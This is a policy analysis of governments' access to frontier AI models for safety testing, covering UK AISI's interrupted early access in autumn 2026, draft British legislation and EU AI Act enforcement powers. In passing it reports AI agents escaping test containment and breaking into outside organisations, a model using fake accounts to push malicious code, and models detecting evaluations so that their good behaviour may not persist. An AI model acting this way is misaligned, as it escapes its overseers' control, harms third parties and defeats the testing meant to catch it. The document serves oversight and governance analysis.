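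AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers would not have that setup, so the 8% rate is a poor guide to everyday use. It is more relevant to what could happen if someone obtained an unprotected version, or if a company ran one internally without proper containment.

Both models had been released to selected users by then, and Anthropic, OpenAI and the two governments had all had chances to examine them before launch. Like the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, the test results support continuing access after launch. The episode also complicates the case for giving AISI more power, because legislators might reasonably require better containment from government testers before compelling companies to hand over unprotected models.

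In the October follow-up, Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models had behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about why. One explanation was better training. The other was that the newer models detected the evaluation, in which case their good behaviour might not last outside the test. AISI could dispute the company's findings because it had its own data, whereas a regulator that relied on the developer's reports would have had much less basis for doing so.

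### Autumn 2026, by date

American officials had begun to influence who could use new models well before the AISI request. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies and other organizations could get the latest models. Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the early users themselves, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The AISI request applied this kind of control to an allied government.

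On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences with relaxed safeguards, without first giving it to AISI. Anthropic said the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI before a release. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and other companies, but did not say whether AISI had seen the model.

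OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and AISI tested it that week. OpenAI classed the model's hacking ability as "critical", so Mythos 5.1's dangerous hacking ability alone can't explain Anthropic's omission. But the government had lifted its export controls on Anthropic only two months earlier, and with conditions, so Anthropic had more reason than OpenAI to be careful. Officials may also not yet have asked OpenAI to hold anything back.

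On 9 September, the British trade press picked up the story from the Financial Times. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that the omission had raised fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. At this point it looked like the company's own decision.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The same day, President Trump met the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations in New York.

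On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had lacked access to Anthropic's model.

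On 25 September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to the three models launched on 22 September and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had withheld in a month. This case is less certain than the first, because Stan mentions only Mythos 5.1 as withheld by Anthropic and neither company replied to Kelly's request for confirmation.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the White House. Reuters interpreted this as a softer stance on international work on AI safety (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

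Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and this time AISI tested a version before release. In December, AISI published a result from that test in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

| Model | Release | AISI's access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September, to American organisations only | None before release |
| Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | Tested in the week of release |
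| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | Reportedly none before release |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Reportedly none before release |
| Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | Tested before release |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was longer for Anthropic, whose Mythos 5.1 came out 40 days before news of the reversal. AISI would normally have had the model some days before its release.

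### Whose consent AISI needs

The White House's stated reason has some merit, since a model that is very good at finding software flaws will probably find some in American government systems, and it makes sense to repair them before more people get the model. The official also said this had been policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's attacks on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch, unless American agencies had already finished with the model by then.

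The request may have effectively denied AISI any testing before release, although its terms only put AISI second in the queue. AISI had sometimes had only a few days with Anthropic's models, far less than the 30 days that the June executive order allows American agencies. If Anthropic launches a model soon after the American review ends, and AISI has to wait for that review, AISI gets little or no time to test the model before release.

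Losing early access matters less for a public model, because AISI can test it as a customer from the day it is released. The loss was greater with Mythos 5.1, which nobody outside the chosen American organisations could use. AISI could still estimate what closed models could do by studying open-weight ones. It reports that the best recent open models match the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. This suggests that without early access to restricted models, AISI would see comparable abilities about half a year late.

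The autumn events only partly fit the prediction that access shrinks when the interests of developer and government diverge. Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to avoid AISI, which had tested its models for two years and helped it repair its safeguards, but it did have an interest in staying on good terms with the American government. The commerce secretary praised Anthropic's compliance the day after Mythos 5.1 came out, though the timing may be a coincidence. Still, the American government seems to have been the main obstacle, and AISI had no agreement with that government guaranteeing access.

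It is unclear why the White House changed its mind. British officials may have persuaded it, perhaps by pointing to other allies' interest in AISI's work. The agencies may have finished the reviews that worried them, or decided that free tests by a skilled ally were worth having. Any of these reasons would favour voluntary arrangements, because it would mean AISI was useful enough that others wanted it back. But the decision may instead have reflected a passing mood in the administration, which would be less encouraging because the mood could change again.

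The reversal allowed companies to share models with AISI but did not require them to, so Mythos 5.2 is better evidence of recovery than the Telegraph's report. Mythos 5.2 is one model from one company, but that company, Anthropic, had withheld a model in September and had the most to fear from displeasing the White House.

Access may also be losing some of its value. When AISI tested the pre-release Mythos 5.2, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and the result is hard to interpret if the model suspects it is being tested. The same doubt divided AISI and Anthropic over the July follow-up. A law could guarantee AISI a copy of the model, but the results would still be hard to interpret.

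### Would a British statute have made a difference?

In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, criticised AISI for relying on voluntary cooperation and lacking a connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Suppose Parliament had already passed a level 4 law requiring developers to give AISI access before offering a frontier model in Britain. Countries often regulate foreign products by setting such conditions for entry to their market.

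Such a law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations and there was no British launch to attach a condition to. This is a serious gap, because developers are likely to restrict their most dangerous models this way. Parliament could try imposing a broader duty on any frontier developer with staff or customers in Britain, but it would then be threatening to fine an American company for following a request from the American government about a model that nobody in Britain could buy.

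The law would have had more effect with Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models, assuming the companies meant to sell them in Britain at launch. The White House's request, as reported, cited no legal power. A company with a legal duty to AISI could have told the White House that it had no choice, which is much easier than refusing as a favour to a foreign institute. The companies might also have asked Washington for an exception, since a delayed British launch would have cost them money.

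But the White House could have turned its request into an order. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June would have covered most of AISI's staff, and a company would have had to obey it or go to court, even if its legal basis was doubtful. Faced with an American ban on sharing the model and a British ban on selling it untested, the company would probably have postponed the British launch, leaving Britain with neither the model nor the test. A level 5 power would have had much the same result, because a British regulator can keep a model out of Britain but can't stop Americans from using it, or stop criminals elsewhere from using it against British targets.

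A statute might have helped most by setting a timetable. Washington had asked to go first, and a law that gave AISI a fixed number of days before any British launch would have been compatible with that request, though it would have delayed the launch in Britain. A duty to notify AISI of new models would also have revealed omissions sooner. Parliament and the public learned of this one from a newspaper in September. Neither provision would have been likely to restore access faster than diplomacy did, because regulators seldom complete an enforcement case in 40 days.

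Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead conclude from the suspension that AISI can't take privileged access for granted. They want the institute to do more work that doesn't require such access, such as supporting British companies that audit AI systems and researching ways to verify what AI agents do. This would make AISI less vulnerable to losing access, and some of the work would be useful to any future regulator. It would not replace early warning about closed models, which was the purpose Sunak gave for AISI in 2023 and the main reason other governments have paid attention to the institute.

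On 30 November, Burnham called for a G-20 agreement on AI in 2027, after AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If the agreement included a promise not to obstruct testing by allied institutes, it would address the weakness that became clear in the autumn, which a British act can't fully fix, but the government that closed AISI's access in September would have to consent.

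## British attempts to give access a legal basis

British ministers began making the case for binding rules on AI developers in February 2024, when AISI was three months old. By late November 2026, no law entitled the institute to access a model. The closest they had come was a clause tabled in October for a cybersecurity bill. The government and a critic describe that clause so differently that it could belong at level 4 of the scale or below it.

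### Two governments' promises

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government made the February 2024 case in its reply to a public consultation on AI. Britain had left AI to its existing regulators, each of which supervises companies that use the technology in one field, such as medicine or finance. The government acknowledged that a company that builds a general-purpose model affects every field at once, yet may answer to none of those regulators. It concluded that the most capable models would probably need binding requirements eventually.

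It attached conditions, however. Ministers would first have to decide that voluntary measures and existing laws were failing to control the risks, and then find a targeted remedy. Even developers who disliked regulation therefore had a reason to cooperate with AISI, because visible cooperation made the conditions harder to meet. There is no sign that ministers intended this, but it is one way voluntary testing could have delayed a law.

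Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, with no such conditions. After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim but didn't include an AI bill. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill the following year would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers.

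Kyle planned to make the agreements binding, which would have been level 4, and to give the institute its own legal footing, which would have been level 3. Either reform could have gone ahead without the other. Lord Vallance, the science minister, said that testing might stay voluntary, which would have left only the level 3 reform.

The bill never appeared. The Guardian described the original plan as a short bill requiring developers to hand over large models for AISI to test. In February 2025 the newspaper reported that ministers were holding it back to stay in line with the Trump administration. By June, it reported, Kyle wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant a longer wait.

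Ministers had several political reasons to wait, none of which depended on the quality of AISI's tests. They wanted AI companies to invest in Britain and feared that new rules would put them off. The Trump administration disliked foreign regulation of American technology companies. Parliament was also in a bitter dispute over training AI on copyrighted work, and any AI bill would have attracted amendments about it.

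Another reason was that the science was immature. That is a good argument against letting an official ban a model because of one test score, but a much weaker one against a duty to provide access, because an act could require developers to hand over their models and let AISI choose and update the tests.

In the British case, the bill's content fits the preparation view better than its timing does. According to the Guardian, the abandoned bill would have turned AISI's existing practice into a duty and given the work to AISI itself. But ministers promised legislation before AISI had done much testing, and the bill became less likely as AISI gained experience. Ministers returned to the subject after AI agents broke out of their tests in July 2026. That summer, eWeek reported that the government was considering a statutory basis for testing before release.

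### What the minister announced on 12 October

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, set out the government's position in a speech and a written statement on 12 October, the day after news broke that the White House had stopped objecting to early British access. In the statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan told Parliament that ministers had worked with developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks ran from a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York.

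Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which AISI was then evaluating. This is weak evidence that access had fully recovered, because the White House's reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement also gave AISI no legal right of access to the next model. Ministers had solved the problem through diplomacy and would have to do so again if it recurred.

Narayan (2026) was more open to new laws in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but added that the government would not "look to law alone". He compared the present with the 1830s, when existing laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors.

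Narayan used the comparison to argue for building up an expert institute, which it supports well. It also supports giving that institute powers, because the factory inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, and so has the expertise that the early factory laws lacked, but it has no equivalent right of entry.

Narayan's advice to developers shows how little the government could require of them. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he told them to listen to their own scientists' warnings, investigate unexpected behaviour and, if they could not control the risks, "do not release the system". Britain had no law on frontier models, so a company that ignored this advice would not have broken any such law.

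The government also had a new reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It was using frontier models to find weaknesses in its own software, and two pilot programmes had found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. Narayan announced an urgent extension of this work. A minister who threatens a developer with fines may therefore be threatening a supplier the government relies on for its own security. Narayan didn't give this as a reason for caution, but it probably matters more as the models improve.

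### What the October clause would allow

Narayan said the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. The bill updates rules requiring operators of essential services, such as health care, energy and drinking water, to protect their computer systems, and extends those rules to new kinds of company. In a Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister listed large data centres, firms that run other organisations' IT, and companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances.

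A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a modest purpose, which is to help the government learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. This fits Narayan's earlier statement about reporting near misses, understanding AI incidents and reducing AI risks across organisations.

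In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for the website UnHerd, Smith (2026) describes a much bigger change. On Smith's reading, ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models. They could impose sanctions on companies that didn't comply.

Both descriptions could be right, because governments often ask for wide powers and say they intend to use them narrowly. Much would depend on the secondary legislation, the detailed regulations that ministers write under powers an act gives them. Parliament can approve or reject these regulations but normally can't amend them. The clause probably wouldn't require any developer to submit to a test as soon as the bill became law. But if Smith is right about its breadth, ministers could later create a level 4 duty without another act.

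Smith says that AI developers could come within the bill as critical suppliers, meaning companies whose failure could seriously disrupt an essential service. If an energy company or data centre used a model, the bill might cover both the model and its developer. This could include an open-weight model that the energy company had downloaded and adapted, in which case the developer might not know it had a British user.

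Smith's main complaint is that the powers would apply to companies anywhere in the world. But according to *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, the bill already covered listed providers that serve the UK, wherever they are established. A law that exempted foreign suppliers would miss nearly all the frontier developers and put British firms at a disadvantage. Britain might not be able to enforce such a law, however, against a company with few British staff or assets.

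As introduced in 2025, the bill set its highest fine for ordinary breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. If the sanctions on AI developers followed that scale, a company with annual revenue of £20 billion could be fined up to £800 million, a serious threat compared with the embarrassment a developer now risks by refusing AISI.

Even on Smith's reading, the clause would be an awkward basis for testing before release. No hospital or power company depends on an unreleased model, so a new model might fall outside the rules until an essential service started using it. Ministers might avoid this by writing regulations that covered a developer's future models once the developer became a critical supplier. The rules would still be hard to apply to a model that wasn't launched in Britain, such as Mythos 5.1.

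The bill's subject also limits what the clause could cover. Narayan spoke of using the bill to deal with cyber risks and loss of control, both of which could threaten the computer systems of essential services. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall less clearly within the bill's scope. AISI tests for both hacking and biological weapons risks, so the clause might give a legal basis to only part of its work.

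Smith also argues that regulation is already delaying Britain's access to new models, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The EU has an AI law and Britain doesn't, so these figures are some evidence that stricter rules bring more delay, though the gap is only four percentage points. But a frontier AI law can't explain the 7% in Britain, so other laws or ordinary commercial decisions must account for it.

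The Labour MP Alex Sobel had already tried to use the bill to create a stronger power. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, proposed in the Commons, would have allowed regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems running in one, during an AI emergency. This power would have approached level 5, although it was limited to emergencies. It would have been easier to enforce than a duty on foreign developers because the data centres are in Britain. But it would not have covered models running on computers abroad, which many British customers use, and closing a data centre could have cut off hospitals or banks that relied on it.

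### How far the bill has gone

Smith wrote that the government had introduced the clause at the last stage where peers could make substantial changes, and that Monday 26 October would probably be the only real chance to examine it. This criticism has merit, because MPs had finished their detailed work on the bill before the clause existed, and a short debate on Lords amendments is a poor substitute. Smith's description of the change as quiet is less fair, because Narayan had told Parliament a week earlier that something like it was under consideration.

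Peers had other concerns about the bill and defeated the government twice in October, according to Martin (2026) in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. They voted for regular reviews of whether the law was fit for purpose and, separately, for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cybersecurity. Regular reviews would be especially useful for the AI clause because nobody can know in 2026 what ministers will want to inspect in 2030.

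On 24 November, MPs voted by 260 to 98 to reject Lords Amendment 108 to the bill, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Labour MPs cast nearly all the votes against the amendment, and Conservatives cast most of the votes for it. The amendment was therefore almost certainly a change that peers had made against the government's wishes, not the government's own AI clause. After the vote, the two Houses still disagreed about the text, so the bill could not yet become law.

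The bill was almost finished, which helps to explain why ministers used it. A separate AI bill would have had to start from the beginning. Martin reports that the existing bill had been in development for more than five years, so work on it began before ChatGPT was released. The government therefore had to fit its AI powers into a law designed for power stations and hospitals. A Lords committee on national resilience said in November that the bill's scope was "limited" even for its original purpose.

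### *Guardrails for growth*

MPs made the most detailed British case for a law while the bill was still in Parliament. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The committee has members from three parties, and its chair, Liam Byrne, belongs to the governing party. The committee can't force ministers to accept its recommendations.

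The second gap on its list is the "lack of statutory powers for model access". The committee called AISI's work invaluable, but found that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

The committee's list went well beyond access, and the government's October announcements answered only parts of it:

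| Gap the committee identified | What the government offered in October |
| --- | --- |
| No legal power to obtain models | Talks with developers and Washington; possibly powers over suppliers to essential services |
| No independent checks on companies' safety claims | A promise to explore how British hardware expertise could help |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Consideration of how to identify and report near misses |
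| Too little control over training and internal use | Plans for responding after an agent causes serious harm |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | An appeal to companies not to release what they can't control |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | An appeal to companies to listen to their scientists |

The remaining gaps concern definitions of acceptable risk, safety evidence before release, safeguards for irreversible releases, and compensation for people harmed. Requiring safety evidence would be a bigger change than giving AISI access, because the company would have to make a case that its model is safe instead of leaving government testers to find the danger. A short testing period would then be less of a problem for the government.

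The committee acknowledged the main obstacle, which is that American and Chinese companies make most of the most advanced models and are outside Britain's "jurisdictional reach". A national law could still set conditions for selling to British customers. The committee also wants an international convention on AI safety, and published a call for evidence on one for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

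Ministers normally have two months to reply to a select committee, so their formal answer would be due around mid-January 2027. The committee's proposal for a regulator separate from AISI will be one of the harder recommendations to answer, because ministers would have to decide what they want AISI to be.

### Would powers cost AISI its access?

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), an article in The House magazine, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. People who want to keep it as a research body argue that developers cooperate because AISI can't punish them. If AISI could base a fine on the unprotected models and internal documents that developers now share, a company's lawyers would want to check everything before the company shared it, and testers might receive only what the law required.

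This argument has some merit. AISI's repeated rounds of attack and repair depend on engineers on both sides talking openly, which would be harder if their conversations might become evidence. AISI could also lose researchers who joined to study new models and have little interest in enforcement.

But the argument doesn't establish that stronger powers would reduce access. Bank supervisors have strong powers and still see confidential information, partly because banks know that refusing would make matters worse for them. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline in June, the company promised American testers more early access than before. Anthropic had special reasons to please its home government, and a British regulator would have less influence over it, but coercion didn't end the cooperation in that case.

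Supporters of legal powers cite cases where trust was not enough, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 without a British test. Relying on trust has also done little to bring in companies outside the arrangement, which apparently include xAI and Meta.

A separate regulator is meant to satisfy both sides. AISI would continue testing models and advising developers, while the regulator would have the power to demand access, fine companies or stop a release. The difficulty is deciding how much AISI should tell the regulator. If it shares every result, developers will treat its testers as the regulator's investigators and the separation will have little practical effect, but if it shares nothing, the regulator will have to repeat the tests or decide without the best evidence available.

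British cybersecurity has a working version of this arrangement. The National Cyber Security Centre helps organisations that hackers have attacked, while other bodies, including the data protection regulator, can fine those organisations. The centre and the data protection regulator signed an agreement in 2023 under which the centre doesn't pass on information an organisation gave it in confidence without that organisation's consent. The regulator said it would take cooperation with the centre into account when setting fines. This gives a company a reason to ask for help early and be honest about what went wrong.

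AISI could copy much of this, but probably not the rule on consent. A company that has been hacked is usually dealing with harm that has already begun. AISI, by contrast, may find something dangerous in a model that millions of people will be able to use the following week, and the developer could keep the regulator uninformed by withholding consent. A workable law would need an exception for severe findings, defined clearly enough that developers knew in advance what AISI would have to report. Developers would be more guarded about those subjects, which is a real drawback, but they could still discuss ordinary flaws in confidence.

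The regulator could also use its access power only when a developer refused to give AISI the model, time and internal documents it needed. A developer that provided them would have met its legal duty. Most testing would then look much as it does now, and AISI would keep its working relationships. This seems the most promising form of the compromise, though a direct American ban on sharing a model would still defeat it.

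Staffing may be the hardest part. A regulator that can't judge AISI's findings for itself will end up approving whatever AISI recommends, which would give AISI the power that the separation was meant to deny it. The regulator would therefore need its own specialists, and it would be hiring from the same small group of people as AISI and the companies. Ministers could start with a small regulator that handled only refusals and severe findings, and expand it as more people learned to do the work.

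## Laws that arose without testing agreements: the European Union and three American states

Britain has skilled testers but no law that entitles them to access models. The European Union, by contrast, passed its AI Act in 2024, before any developer had signed a testing agreement with the American institute, and is still hiring the people who would use it. California, New York and Illinois also passed laws on frontier models without first testing any. Legislators evidently don't need years of voluntary access before they act. It is less clear whether officials can use such laws well without that experience, because the EU's powers only took effect in August 2026.

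### From a request for information to a fine

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes a series of powers that increase in severity:

1. **Information (Article 91).** The AI Office can require a provider, the Act's word for a company that supplies a model, to hand over technical documentation, reports on the model and summaries of its training data.
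2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** The office can test the model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The office must first consult a board of member states' representatives.
3. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require the provider to obey the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make promises that the provider offers legally binding.
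4. **Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office may conduct an evaluation when a company's documents are not enough to show whether it is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt an evaluation of systemic risk. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The office may, but need not, hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first.

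The European Commission could get deeper access than any testing agreement is known to have provided. Under a memorandum, the developer decides what access testers get and on what terms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission ask for access to the source code, the trained network and the computers that host it, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It may also set a minimum connection speed and make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did.

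Article 92 is therefore level 4 on the scale, and Article 93 is level 5 for models already on sale. The July regulation also allows the Commission to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. This is close to a power to stop a release. A developer might challenge it in court, because the Act requires the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and a ban on release is arguably a new power. The regulation gives a company facing a fine at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, but sets no such period for interim measures.

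The office has to justify each evaluation, and a developer can launch a model without waiting for approval, so none of this amounts to routine testing before release. But a provider that knows it is building a model in the most advanced class has to tell the Commission, so EU officials should at least hear about the model before release, while AISI has no such guarantee.

### A year of duties without enforcement

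Providers have had to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to investigate providers, fine them and obtain their models for evaluation, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

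During the first year the office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and the companies discussed how to assess and reduce risks. The European Commission describes these as its "first tool of choice" and told providers that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". So the EU also cooperated with companies before it could compel them, and it intends to keep cooperating. Unlike in Britain, companies knew the date on which the Commission would be able to compel them.

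The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it as evidence that it meets the binding duties. A company that refuses still has those duties and must show compliance another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information. This gives companies a practical reason to sign that they did not have with a British or American memorandum.

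Signatories to the code promise independent evaluators access, usually for at least 20 business days, but those evaluators don't have to be governments. Months after Anthropic signed, AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. That may not have breached the code, since Anthropic could have used other evaluators to satisfy it, but it suggests the 20-day figure had little effect on how developers scheduled tests before anyone could enforce it.

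### Who would carry out an evaluation

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. By either count, the unit is small compared with AISI, which has more than 100 technical specialists and does not write or enforce regulations. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the group Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

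Outside experts could make up some of the difference. The Commission can keep a standing list of experts and can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, but it has to consider whether an expert has had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people who know how to attack a frontier model's safeguards learned by working for developers. A strict reading of this rule would therefore exclude some of the best candidates, while a loose reading would weaken the independence that is the reason for hiring outsiders.

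There is no public record of the AI Office completing an Article 92 evaluation by early December 2026. Four months is a short time, and the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that some patience is warranted. The Commission opened proceedings against X, TikTok and others soon after that law began to apply to them, but fined nobody in the first year. However, the officials who enforced that law had years of experience with competition cases, while the AI Office has no comparable experience of testing models against a company's wishes.

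The closest thing to a trial of the EU's law so far is the case of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the EU got access to with the company's consent. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the American export directive shut out ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in June. On 10 September a Commission spokesman said that ENISA had "been granted access" and was testing the model, following "constructive engagement" with the company (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

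By then the Commission had held its new powers for more than five weeks. It may have mentioned them in the talks, and Anthropic would have known about them anyway, so the law could have helped secure access. The end of the American restrictions in July is at least as good an explanation. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from a French trade site, seems mistaken in presenting the access as an application of Article 55, which sets out what providers of the riskiest models must do. The power to demand access to a model is in Article 92 and belongs to the Commission and its AI Office.

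BDM also reports that ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic withheld from AISI too before release. Britain did better with the earlier models. AISI received the first Mythos in April and attacked Fable 5's safeguards before that model's June launch. Much of that lead arose before August, while the Commission still couldn't compel anyone. Even so, Britain, with a good testing team and no law, saw these models months before the EU, which had a law but a small team. A developer is probably more willing to give a model to testers who can find flaws it wants to fix.

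### Models that are not on the market

Members of Congress cited the summer break-ins as a reason to act. OpenAI's agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic's model had got into three organisations. Google disclosed a similar case in September. These incidents raised the question of whether the AI Office can do anything about a model that its developer is still testing, and the Act is unclear on this point.

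The doubt arises because the Act is what Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, calls "product legislation" in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Its main concepts are placing a product on the market and putting it into service. The Act also exempts research, so a developer could argue that an unreleased model is research even if it affects other people's computers.

The Commission holds that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, until the model is retired. This is practical because a company can't assess a model's risks properly if it only begins on launch day. The approach works best for a model that is eventually sold in the EU, since the Commission can then ask what the company did beforehand, and less well for one that stays inside the company or goes only to American customers.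 The most dangerous models may be of this second kind. Gori sees no consensus on the point, and no court has ruled on it.

Even a clear power over released models has limits. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider facing a withdrawal order could claim to have fixed the problem, or shut the model down and use a different one. Pandit would prefer regulators to specify precautions in advance, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the model's safety problems.

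The duty to report incidents has also run into problems. In May, OpenAI models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, though the Commission's AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act requires "serious incidents" to be reported without undue delay but doesn't make clear how serious they must be. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that OpenAI was required to report the Hugging Face break-in but that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

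### Letters to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began using its powers quickly. On 1 September it announced that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, a step that can precede a formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The requests covered security, independent outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release. The questions about outside testing give the AI Office a way to check whether signatories are keeping that part of the code.

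OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's break-ins. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. This is the best evidence so far that the Act adds something to voluntary cooperation. The Commission can attach a deadline and a fine to its requests, while AISI and CAISI can only ask again when they find a company's answers inadequate.

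On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who was more cautious, saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could avoid the research exemption by treating the break-ins as a failure to assess risks properly. Doing so would test its view that the duties cover a model's whole life.

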